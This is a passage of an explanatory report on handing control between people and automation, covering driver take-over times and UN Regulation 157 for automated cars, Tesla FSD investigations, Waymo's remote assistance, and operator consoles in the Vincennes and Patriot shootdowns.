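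The other steps can take much longer. In 2017 Zhenji Lu and colleagues showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, 1 to 20 seconds long, and asked them to reconstruct the positions and speeds of the other cars. Accuracy about positions levelled off with clips of about 7 to 12 seconds, but accuracy about relative speeds was still improving at 20 seconds. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after regaining control before their steering settled. A car at 120 km/h travels more than a kilometre in that time. These drivers could steer well enough to stay on the road, but they were poorly prepared to swerve suddenly.

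### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average take-over times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The mean was 2.72 seconds, but the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of the variation came from how much time the drivers had. The mean was 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. In one experiment, people braked for a conspicuous red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average, while in another they had a 60-second countdown and took nearly 20 seconds. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their position before they take the wheel, so take-over time is partly a matter of choice.

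In experiments that compared two conditions directly, drivers took 1.33 seconds longer on average to take over when holding a phone or other device, and were about a second faster the second time they took over than the first. That improvement should make designers wary of the averages, because most experiments tested the same people in several conditions, whereas an owner may get her first urgent request after months of quiet driving. Drivers responded 1.41 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual signal, although only a few experiments made that comparison.

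An average takeover time also hides how long the slowest drivers take. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) examined non-emergency requests to take control, such as a car might make before a planned motorway exit. Twenty-six people drove a simulator at 70 mph and either monitored the automation or read a newspaper. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Reading made their times longer and more variable.

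The table applies these times to a car that is travelling at 120 km/h (33.3 metres a second) and gives the driver 10 seconds' warning. The times for the quick and slow drivers are the extremes from Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, and the average comes from Zhang and colleagues.

| Driver | Time to first action | Distance travelled by then | Warning time left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick | 1.9 seconds | 63 metres | 8.1 seconds |
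| Average | 2.7 seconds | 91 metres | 7.3 seconds |
| Slow | 25.7 seconds | 857 metres | None; it ran out 523 metres earlier |

Ten seconds leaves the first two drivers little, if any, spare time, because they also need to understand the traffic. Lu's participants needed most of 10 seconds, or slightly more, to learn where the other cars were, and longer to judge their speeds. The average driver can have her hands on the wheel in time and still misjudge whether the next lane is free.

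The slow driver may have been able to take over sooner. Nothing in the simulator threatened him, and he would probably have hurried if the car had been heading for a barrier. But hurrying can be dangerous. Eriksson warned that a lead time of about 7 seconds, which some researchers had used for emergencies, could make drivers swerve or brake harshly in routine handovers. Zhang and colleagues likewise mention several experiments in which high workload and short warnings produced fast but hazardous responses.

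Even the long times probably overstate how well real drivers respond. Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car, and participants knew that researchers were watching. Researchers also left out anyone who never responded, because such a person has no take-over time. Zhang and colleagues warn that their averages can't show how much warning is safe, since crashes come from extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep. The car therefore needs a way to deal with unanswered requests. If a million cars each made one request a day and one driver in 10,000 failed to respond, 100 requests would go unanswered every day.

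### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the main international rules for such cars. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version, in force since January 2021, allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h. While the system is on, it must do all the driving and manage every situation, including its own failures. The driver may override it at any time.

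The regulation's term for a takeover request is "transition demand". If the need for the driver is predictable, for example at a motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before that point if she doesn't respond. If the need is unexpected, for example because of missing lane markings or bad weather, the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. It keeps driving in the meantime. It suspends anything unrelated to driving on its built-in displays, such as a film on the centre screen, but this doesn't affect a film on her own phone. The car must also run the wipers, lights and demister so that she can see out.

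If the driver doesn't respond to the request, the car must make the signal more insistent within 4 seconds. It must give her at least 10 seconds in total before it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, a procedure for stopping the car with as little danger as possible. After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre at once. The car turns on its hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 120 km/h, an unanswered request would go as follows.

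| Seconds after the request | What the car does | Distance travelled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Asks the driver to take over and suspends its other displays | 0 metres |
| 4 | Makes the signal more insistent, if it has not already | 133 metres |
| 10 | Starts to slow down | 333 metres |
| 18.3 | Comes to a stop | 472 metres |

The slow driver from Southampton would take hold of the wheel 7 seconds after the car had stopped.

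The table also shows why a request can't protect anyone from a sudden obstacle. To give 10 seconds' warning and then stop short of a broken-down car, the system would have to recognise that car from 472 metres away. If it recognised the car at 200 metres, the driver would have 6 seconds, less than the regulation requires. But the automated car needs only 139 metres to stop at the permitted rate, so it can stop without the driver's help. For anything closer, the regulation provides for an emergency manoeuvre, in which the car brakes as hard as necessary or swerves. On paper, therefore, a Level 3 car that meets the regulation never depends on a quick human response to avoid a collision, unlike the Ford in San Antonio, which depended on one entirely.

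Stopping can also be dangerous, because a minimum risk manoeuvre may leave the car stationary in a motorway lane, as the Honda was when the Ford hit it. The 2023 version of the regulation allows the car to change lanes during the manoeuvre and stop on a hard shoulder or in a refuge. This is much safer if there is one and the car can cross the traffic to reach it.

The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is in her seat, belted and responsive, so she may read but not sleep. Zhang and colleagues go further, arguing that drivers should not use handheld devices if a takeover might be urgent. They think a screen fixed near the windscreen would be safer. Regulation 157 instead reduces the urgency by requiring the car to cope until the driver is ready. This seems better because it doesn't rely on drivers to follow a rule about phones that many already break.

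Few people can buy such a car. In spring 2026 Land Line described Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot as the only Level 3 system available to American consumers, and only on certain roads in California and Nevada. Mercedes has offered it in Germany since 2022, and the latest version works at up to 95 km/h. BMW introduced a system there in 2024 that works at up to 60 km/h. The market may be shrinking, as the German press reported in January 2026 that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class because of weak demand and high costs. But General Motors and Ford have announced systems for 2028 that let drivers look away from the road.

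Manufacturers had good reason to start with slow traffic. At 60 km/h a car covers 167 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 35 metres to stop. The total is less than half the distance in the table. In slow traffic, the drivers behind the car are also probably expecting to brake.

### Transfers that nobody announces

A Level 2 car can start to do something dangerous without its software detecting a problem, so the driver has to notice and take over without being asked. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into reports of this kind about Tesla's FSD, covering about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires, with 23 people injured and none killed.

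In many of the reports, drivers complained that their cars had failed to stop at red lights, or had stopped and then set off again before the light changed. In six crashes, a Tesla using FSD entered a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable fault. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with it. In other reports, cars turned into oncoming lanes, crossed double yellow lines or tried to enter roads the wrong way.

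The agency is asking in particular whether unexpected manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision", meaning that they leave her no real chance to supervise. That is the right question, because a car can move into danger before the driver takes over. In Zhang's collection, the average take-over time with Level 2 automation was 2.14 seconds. A car that sets off against a red light, accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, will move 4.6 metres in that time and need more than another metre to stop, even with hard braking. By then it may be in the path of crossing traffic. If a car doing 50 km/h moves into the path of an oncoming car at the same speed, the gap between them closes by 59 metres before the driver acts.

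A driver whose car pulls away from a red light may well take longer than 2.14 seconds to take over. Participants in those experiments usually got a signal telling them to take over, but she first has to rule out an innocent explanation, such as that the light changed while she was looking at the crossing. The Volvo drivers who watched their car approach an obstacle and left it to steer had the same difficulty. Asking drivers to be attentive doesn't solve this, because even an attentive driver needs to see evidence that the car is making a mistake before she can correct it.

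Some drivers complained that FSD gave no warning. A car that has misread a red light as green can't warn the driver of the error. But it can display the colour it has detected while it waits, and show a planned lane change before starting it. NHTSA is examining both the display of traffic signals and the warnings drivers get about what the car is about to do. A longer pause between showing a manoeuvre and making it would give the driver more time, but the car would hesitate at junctions.

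According to *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026), the number of complaints under investigation had risen to 62 by December 2025, and NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 February 2026 to answer its questions. We can't tell from the complaints how often FSD breaks traffic laws, but the crashes at red lights show that supervision failed at least sometimes in a situation every driver knows how to handle.

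### An accelerator pressed to the floor

Drivers can also take control through their own actions, and they may not notice or intend it. On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 reached the end of Rose Hollow Lane, a residential street in Katy, Texas, with a 30 mph limit. Drivers must turn right there, but the car went straight on and crashed into a house at more than 70 mph, killing Martha Avila, who was 76. FSD was engaged, but the driver had overridden it by fully pressing the accelerator, according to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026).

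Newsday's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reports that the driver had told police the self-driving software was on. His statement is compatible with the car's data, because pressing the accelerator in a Tesla raises the speed without necessarily switching FSD off, much as it does with ordinary cruise control. Regulation 157 similarly defines an override as a driver input that takes priority while the system is still active. The driver may then be controlling the speed while the software is still steering.

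Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote on X that the car had reached 73 mph and that the accelerator was still pressed after the crash. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the driver was not drunk, according to the police report, and was cooperating. The local news site Covering Katy reports that prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July. The NTSB has not yet given a probable cause.

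The data are strong evidence that the software did not set the speed. They don't show why the driver pressed the pedal, or whether he knew which pedal it was. Even in cars with no automation, people sometimes press the accelerator instead of the brake, then press harder when the car doesn't slow down. Deliberate acceleration or a medical emergency would leave the same record. If he did confuse the pedals, supervising the software could have made that mistake more likely, because a driver whose feet have been idle has to find the brake without having just used it. He might also have blamed the software for the surge and not realized he was pressing the wrong pedal. That is speculation about this crash, but investigators can test the general idea in a simulator.

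A mistaken driver would have had little time to realise his mistake. If the car was travelling at 30 mph when he floored the pedal and accelerated at 4 metres per second squared, it would have reached 73 mph in 4.8 seconds, after travelling 110 metres.

Designers can reduce this risk by making an override obvious, with a sound and a message that the car is no longer controlling its speed. In the Key Largo crash that led to the *Benavides* verdict, the driver's foot on the accelerator had also overridden the cruise control, while he apparently still expected the car to help him. Designers can also set a threshold that filters out accidental inputs, as Regulation 157 requires for the steering wheel. Or they can limit what the pedal does when the cameras detect a wall ahead, the way an Airbus in normal law limits what a pilot can do with the sidestick.

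A limit on the accelerator pedal that applied only when the car would reach the end of the road within a few seconds would rarely hinder a driver who meant to accelerate. But drivers occasionally need full power, for instance to get off a level crossing, and a camera that mistook a shadow for a wall would take it away. The limit would therefore need good evidence from more than one sensor, since software that overrules a person on bad data can also kill people, as the 737 MAX showed.

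### Both hands on one wheel

In all these cases, control switches from one party to another. David Abbink, Mark Mulder and Erwin Boer proposed doing without a switch in a 2012 paper on haptic shared control, in which the driver and the machine both continuously apply force to the same steering wheel or pedal. The driver feels the machine's force and can yield to it, resist it or overpower it, and authority shifts gradually with how hard each pushes. Abbink and his colleagues wanted the driver to remain in control throughout and to get continuous feedback on the automation's actions and limits.

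In a simple model of shared steering, the machine has a target angle *m* for the wheel and the driver holds it at angle *d*. The machine pushes back with a torque of *K* × (*d* − *m*), where *K* is a stiffness that the designer chooses. If *K* is 0.2 newton metres per degree, holding the wheel 10 degrees from the target takes 2 newton metres, a light pull. If *K* is 2, it takes 20, which would be a struggle. The driver steers alone when *K* is zero, and the machine does when *K* is very high. The stiffness can also vary. If it drops when the machine's estimate of the lane markings is uncertain, the driver feels the wheel go slack, which would warn her without her having to look at a display.

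In 2015 Sebastiaan Petermeijer, Abbink and Joost de Winter tested several versions of steering guidance on 32 people in a simulator. Drivers with continuous guidance kept closer to the middle of the lane than they did alone, and doubling its strength improved their lane keeping further. When the researchers switched the guidance off without warning, drivers who had been getting it continuously steered worse for a short time, but those whose system had pushed only when they strayed more than half a metre did not. Shared control therefore doesn't eliminate the out-of-the-loop problem, but a driver whose hands are already on the wheel has fewer steps to complete when taking over.

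Some Level 2 cars partly share control by keeping lane centring on when the driver steers. In others, a firm turn of the wheel switches it off, which makes steering feel like a decision to give up the automation. In an IIHS survey published in 2025, owners of the more cooperative systems were more likely than Tesla owners to say they would steer for themselves in a worrying situation. Stated intentions are weak evidence of behaviour, and the two groups of owners may differ in other ways, but the design costs little.

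Shared steering would have done less for the driver in San Antonio. He could still have read the map with his hands on the wheel while the car kept him in the lane, heading towards the Honda. The car would also have needed to share control of the pedals. Researchers have built accelerators that push back against the foot as the gap to the car in front closes, but these depend on the car detecting the vehicle ahead, and the Ford did not detect the Honda. Many buyers would also object to shared steering, because they pay for a hands-free system so that they can let go of the wheel.

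### Automation that adapts to the driver

Adaptive automation adjusts how much the machine does to suit the circumstances or the person's condition. It could take over more when a driver is overloaded and return some of the work when she has too little to do. In 1996 Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy had participants in a flight simulation take over engine monitoring from a machine for ten minutes in the middle of a session. These participants then caught more of the machine's failures than people who had relied on the automation throughout. A car could similarly prompt its driver to drive manually for a few minutes on a quiet road, which would also give her some of the practice that Bainbridge thought operators needed.

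The timing of a handover matters a great deal. Merat's experiment compared automation that switched off at regular intervals with automation that switched off when the driver had looked away from the road for too long. Drivers steered less steadily after the second kind of handover. Handing control to a driver because she has stopped paying attention puts her in charge when she is least ready. The car can avoid this by driving on while it gets her attention, and slowing down if it can't.

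Igor Cherepinsky, who was in charge of autonomous helicopter programmes at Sikorsky, described a more ambitious way to share control in Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity*. The computer would always be on, like a co-pilot, whether the pilot wanted to fly the whole mission by hand or none of it. It would monitor the pilot's inputs, offer to take over tasks when he seemed overloaded, and return them only when it had confirmed he was ready. The usual alternative, Cherepinsky said, is that "when we don't know how to do something, we just hand the control back".

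Waiting until the pilot is ready works only if the computer can keep flying in the meantime. Air France 447's autopilot disconnected because it lost the airspeed readings it needed. To delay the handover, the computer would have needed another way to hold the aircraft steady, such as a fixed pitch and thrust, until the crew understood the failure. Such a fallback is the aircraft equivalent of a car's minimum risk manoeuvre, and it is harder to build than a system that estimates whether a pilot is ready. Adaptive systems also change modes without a human command, and pilots often miss these changes.

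### Leaving out the human backup

Google gave up early on handing control back to the driver and decided to build only cars that would never need a passenger to drive. In 2012 it had lent employees cars that could drive themselves on motorways, on condition that they watched the road and stayed ready to take over. Cameras recorded them putting on make-up, using their phones and, in one case, sleeping at about 55 mph. John Krafcik, who ran Waymo, the successor to Google's self-driving project, said in 2017 that the footage was frightening and that people who had lost track of the situation found it hard to take over. Waymo's taxis now carry passengers in several American cities without a driver.

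The case for skipping the intermediate levels rests partly on employees falling asleep, and partly on how much a Level 3 car must already do without its driver. It must be able to drive safely for at least 10 seconds after it asks for help, and then stop safely if none comes. A car that can do this doesn't need the driver in an emergency. It needs the driver only to get it through places it can't manage, such as roadworks, so that it doesn't have to stop there. It may not be worth designing seats, displays and warnings around the driver for that.

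A driver who answers most requests to take over may be worth having, because she reduces how often the car has to stop. Suppose a car meets something it can't handle once every 500 kilometres of motorway. With nobody to take over, it stops each time. If a driver responds to 95 per cent of requests, it stops once every 10,000 kilometres. The driver makes a mediocre system usable, so the manufacturer can sell it years before it could sell one that needs no driver. A system without a driver has to be much better, which is why Waymo needed more than a decade and still limits its cars to areas it has prepared for.

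The same argument counts more strongly against Level 2, which relies on the driver in emergencies as well. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist with the US Army, wrote of a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and fully reliable automation. He was discussing the Patriot missile system, Breaking Defense reports, but the phrase also fits a car that drives well enough that people stop watching, even though it still needs supervision.

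Waymo's record so far supports its choice to skip levels. In a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million miles, the company's own researchers reported roughly 80 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. The comparison does not show that this choice caused the reduction, because Waymo also spent far more on sensors and maps than a manufacturer could spend on an ordinary car.

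Critics point out that Waymo still relies on people. In an uncertain situation, such as a blocked street, one of its cars can send a question to staff in a remote centre, who answer it or suggest a path. Waymo says the car controls the driving throughout. This is an important difference from Level 3, because the car can wait at the kerb for an answer, so a remote worker who takes 25 seconds only delays the passenger. The worker also has a single job and can pass a question to a colleague.

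Remote help can run short when many cars need it at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo said the cars had sent a surge of requests to confirm what to do at the dark junctions. In a hypothetical fleet of 3,000 cars, if each car sends one request an hour and each answer takes 20 seconds, 17 people can handle them all. If each car sends a request every 5 minutes, it takes 200 people. Even a million private cars would not have this problem in a power cut if each had a driver on board, although some drivers would be asleep and not ready to take over.

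The other reply is that most people can't use a Waymo, and nobody can buy one. Dealers sell Level 2 systems, and telling buyers to wait for something better means telling them to drive by hand for years. They would lose some comfort on long journeys but, going by Cicchino's study of crash rates, probably not much safety. They would still have automatic emergency braking, which works well while a person is driving.

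## Operator consoles in air defence weapons

An air defence crew that distrusts its automation can't switch it off and work by hand, as a driver can, because nobody can track a distant missile by eye and calculate where to intercept it. The crew also rarely sees its targets. Nearly everything it knows about an aircraft 20 miles away comes from the console, and it can't check the display by looking outside.

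### Tracks, labels and modes

A typical Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, according to *Patriot*, a reference page from the Washington research institute CSIS. On an Aegis warship, operators sit at separate consoles in a combat information centre and talk over shared voice circuits.

Repeated radar echoes from one object form a track, a numbered record of its position, course, speed and altitude. The crew or the software then identifies the track, for instance as friend, unknown or hostile, based on where the object is flying, how fast, what signals it emits and how it answers an IFF (identification friend or foe) query. The query is a radio signal that a transponder on the aircraft answers with a code. Only military aircraft use some of the codes, but they can also send the civil code that airliners use. An aircraft that doesn't answer isn't necessarily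 hostile, because its transponder may be off or broken.

Both systems let the crew hand over more or less of the work, as unclassified descriptions collected by Kahn and colleagues show.

| What the software does besides tracking | Name in Aegis | Name in Patriot | What the crew does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Manual identification | Manual identification | Identifies, decides and fires |
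| Identifies tracks | IFF and identification doctrines | Automatic identification | Decides and fires |
| Also picks out the threats | Auto SM | Semi-automatic engagement | Orders each engagement |
| Also fires | Auto-Special | Automatic engagement | Can halt an engagement |

The crew is in the loop in the first three rows and on the loop in the last. Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications* explains that on-the-loop control is attractive in missile defence because of its speed.

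### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and fighters. About seven minutes later, two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, which compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. Its report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), found that the two differed sharply.

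| | What crew members reported | What the Aegis tapes recorded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IFF reply | A military code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters | Only a civil code |
| Altitude shortly before firing | Falling, to about 7,800 feet | Rising, to nearly 13,000 feet |
| Speed | About 445 knots | About 380 knots |

The military code probably came from a different aircraft. An operator had selected the airliner on his IFF display as it left Bandar Abbas, but the display kept querying the area he had first pointed it at. For almost 90 seconds, it checked for replies from the airport while the airliner flew away. Radio signals travelled unusually far in that day's weather, so a military aircraft on the ground could have replied.

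The code appeared only briefly. The tactical information coordinator, who helped keep the air picture up to date, queried the airliner again and got only the civil code. By then the operator had announced a possible F-14, and somebody had labelled the track "F-14" on the large screens that the captain and his senior officers used.

Those screens could not show altitude. An officer had to select the track and read the altitude on his own console. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, he had to remember the number and look again later. The ship's own radio warnings to the aircraft gave its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, which showed that it was climbing. One officer noticed the climb, jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial flight. The captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him.

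When the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, the coordinator began to report that it was descending. He repeated this with growing urgency and was reportedly yelling by the end. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed the reports on without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. He said afterwards that he'd had no reason to doubt his colleagues. Rogers's own display was set to show the gunboats. He decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the aircraft.

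Nobody has fully explained the reports of a descent. Navy medical specialists thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the coordinator to distort what he saw. Fogarty also thought the coordinator might have read out the range, which was falling, as if it were the altitude.

*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) recounts a later theory that the crew looked up the wrong aircraft. The airliner's track number had changed from 4474 to 4131, and the system had given the old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up in which two aircraft shared a number on the data link. But his timeline shows that about two minutes before the missiles hit, an operator called up 4474 for 5 seconds and got an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots, very close to the speed the crew wrongly reported for the airliner. The match may be a coincidence, but it makes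 the theory hard to dismiss.

The crew's memories were also unreliable. The airliner did descend through 7,800 feet, but not until 33 seconds after the missile hit it. The Pentagon repeated the mistake in its first public account, saying that the aircraft was diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

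Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner's climb and civil code, but the people making the decision weren't reading the consoles that showed them. People also had to draw the conclusion from these data. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his endorsement of Fogarty's report that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that nobody had ever claimed it could. The inquiry therefore doesn't support Kahn and colleagues' statement that Aegis had identified the airliner as civilian, and the crew didn't overrule a correct answer from the machine.

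The senior officers disagreed about how much this mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. General George Crist, who had ordered the inquiry, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft was unidentified, had left a military airfield, was heading for the ship and had ignored its warnings. He thought it would have remained a suspected enemy even if it was climbing.

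The captain of the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, saw the same aircraft and judged it harmless. But it wasn't flying towards his ship, so a mistake would have been less dangerous for him.

### Friendly aircraft labelled as missiles

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles. It did this well, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. Patriot crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight clear successes and one probable success.

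Patriot batteries also shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado, killing both its crew. About ten days later another hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Between these two incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery and destroyed the radar, without killing anyone.

The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. IFF should have caught such errors, but the encrypted military version performed very poorly, as it had in training exercises. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The crews also could not easily check a classification against other systems, because the links between Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft were too weak to combine what each detected.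 A battery could be "very much alone", with a poor connection even to its own battalion.

Accounts differ on how much the crew decided in the Tornado shootdown. Breaking Defense says that Patriots were then in automatic mode and fired unless someone stopped them. A British inquiry that Ding cites says the crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage. Kahn and colleagues say that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed a wrong identification. A crew with a minute to decide and no way to check a "missile" label may well act the same in either mode.

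After the Tornado shootdown, the Army tried to put people in control by keeping the launchers on standby, while leaving the computers in automatic mode to keep tracking threats. When a false missile track appeared, a battalion officer ordered, "bring your launchers to ready". According to Breaking Defense, he meant the crew to prepare to fire. But this reconnected the launchers to a computer that already had a target and was authorised to fire, and they fired. This was a mode error, since the same order would have been harmless with the computer in semi-automatic mode.

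In early 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate the crews' performance. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that he worried about a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". John Hawley, who studied the problem for the laboratory, had more than 35 years' experience with such systems when he published his account, *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Breaking Defense quotes his conclusion that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

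Hawley also traced much of Patriot's software to Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles in the upper atmosphere. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been hostile, and a single missed warhead could have destroyed a city. Patriot kept Safeguard's bias toward firing but operated in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

### Why a small error rate produces many false alarms

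A crew can trust an alarm less when real targets are rare, as with the software that flagged military vehicles. Suppose a system tracks 10 hostile objects and 10,000 friendly aircraft. It identifies every hostile object correctly and mistakes 0.1 per cent of the friendly aircraft for hostile ones. Of the 20 objects it labels hostile, 10 are friendly.

The real ratio in 2003 was less favourable than the one in the example. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and there were nine missile engagements. Two of the 11 targets that Patriots fired at were friendly. Measured against all sorties, those two wrongful shootdowns are an error rate of about 1 in 20,000, which looks excellent in a test report.

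To separate the 10 real threats from the 10 false alarms, the crew needs evidence that the software hasn't already used. Suppose 90 per cent of friendly aircraft are on a route that the air force has announced in advance, and 10 per cent of hostile objects are too. A crew that sees the routes on its console and fires only at objects outside them will shoot at nine of the 10 hostile objects and one of the 10 friendly aircraft, so nine out of 10 shots are correct but one attacker gets through.

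This works only if the extra evidence is independent. A second screen that repeats the label "missile" or a confidence score calculated from the same faulty track adds nothing. For the two aircraft in 2003, the view from another radar, a working IFF reply or a plot of the flight path would have been useful evidence. A ballistic missile follows an arc that no aircraft flies, so a crew that saw the path next to the label would have had reason to question the label, if the radar had tracked the aircraft correctly. A plot might not have protected the F/A-18, because Patriot radars working close together could produce false tracks that looked like missiles, and a plot of a false track would have looked like one too.

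### The organisation or the software

Kahn and colleagues attribute much of the difference between Patriot and Aegis accidents to the services that operated the systems. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said the training relied on rote drills at the expense of judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust it. The Navy expected several qualified sailors to work on identifying a track even when Aegis could do it alone, and a training manual warned them that IFF might malfunction. The Army relied more on automation than the Navy did, but both services killed people they had not intended to attack.

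The comparison shows that neither habit is safe by itself. It is weaker as an explanation of the *Vincennes*, because the Navy manual dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown. The manual's advice isn't especially cautious either. Sailors who distrust their equipment can still be quick to fire under it, because they must assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and the right IFF reply doesn't come.

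Ding thinks the decisive mistakes came years earlier, when contractors wrote the software. Under the "waterfall" method, developers settle the requirements, then design, build and test the system, so operators first try it when major changes are too expensive. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had served in the Vietnam War on ships with similar equipment. In the 1970s he pushed for a display of how fast a target's altitude was changing, and ended up screaming at his boss about it. He recalled that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours.

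Ding finds a similar pattern in Patriot. Hawley said that an insect landing on one early interface could change its settings, but the Army had already spent the money and fielded it anyway. Operational tests had also shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in the operators' training. Even the laboratory's review, which had started with the crews' vigilance, ended by warning against blaming them too much.

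The evidence about particular faults is strong. The missing indicator Jaffe described would have addressed what the *Vincennes* crew got wrong, and Crowe independently suggested showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens after the shootdown. The evidence for the general claim about waterfall development is weaker. Most large American military software of the period was developed that way, including systems that never caused a disaster, so the method alone can't explain why these systems did. Ding's example of the alternative is an Air Force flight-scheduling program that its developers repaired within hours during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. The example shows the value of quick feedback from users, but scheduling flights doesn't involve deciding whether to shoot.

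On Ding's account, the services' own choices could also have mattered. Rogers had rearranged his crew so that one officer advised him on air threats, coordinated air defence for the whole group of ships and reported to headquarters by radio. A less experienced officer, not yet fully qualified for the post, took over the ship's air defence console. Fogarty thought the changes had weakened the checking of reports. With better staffing, somebody might have read the altitude. A trend arrow on the large screen would have been more dependable, because Rogers would have seen it even if nobody had thought to check the altitude.

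### What the console should do

A console should show the evidence for a track's label and how old that evidence is. On the *Vincennes*, an IFF reply received once, minutes earlier, became a lasting "F-14" label on the main screen. A better display would have shown that the military code appeared only once, when it appeared, and that later queries returned only the civil code. Fogarty recommended letting the IFF display follow the selected track automatically, which would remove the probable source of the error. A display should also warn operators when a track gets a new number and when an old number passes to another aircraft.

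The crew must be able to see at a glance whether the system will fire by itself. In 2003 that depended on both the computer's mode and the launchers' status, so the console should have displayed their combined effect. A message such as "will fire at track 12 when launchers are ready" would have shown the battalion officer what his order would do.

Firing should require a deliberate act that serves no other purpose, so making a launcher ready shouldn't also release a pending engagement. A separate act prevents a crew from launching a missile by accident, but it doesn't guarantee a good decision, since Rogers turned a firing key and an operator pressed a button marked for authorising fire.

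Operators should be able to stop an engagement faster than they can start one, in every mode. On the morning the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, one of its Phalanx guns was in automatic mode with "hold fire" switched on, so the crew could keep it tracking without letting it shoot. Operators have to order a hold early, however. The ship launched its missiles when the airliner was 10 nautical miles away and they hit it at 8, which left only seconds to reverse the decision.

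Crews need training in which the machine is wrong, because people who have seen an aid fail check it more thoroughly. According to Ding, crews in Aegis tests could predict the general direction, timing and type of the next threat. A US government audit released three weeks after the *Vincennes* shootdown listed many limitations of the testing. Fogarty proposed live exercises in which some approaching drones behaved like airliners, with the right transponder codes, close to others that behaved like attackers. Patriot crews could similarly practise with an aircraft that the software mislabels as a missile.

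The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It also requires training and doctrine that teach operators and commanders what the system can and can't do in realistic conditions, and periodic reviews of both.

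These requirements support a visible mode, an easy stop and training on failures, but they don't specifically include the evidence behind a classification, its age or an independent source to check it against. The large screens on the *Vincennes* were arguably easy to understand, but they didn't show that the aircraft was climbing. An official applying the directive would have to work out what an operator needs to know in a particular engagement, which is harder than checking whether he can read the display.

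### The cost of waiting

Every extra check takes time, and the delay can kill people on the defending side. A ballistic missile travelling at 1,500 metres a second covers 15 kilometres in 10 seconds. In 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the US frigate *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the ship never fired back. The US military then told its captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first, and Rogers was acting under those rules a year later.

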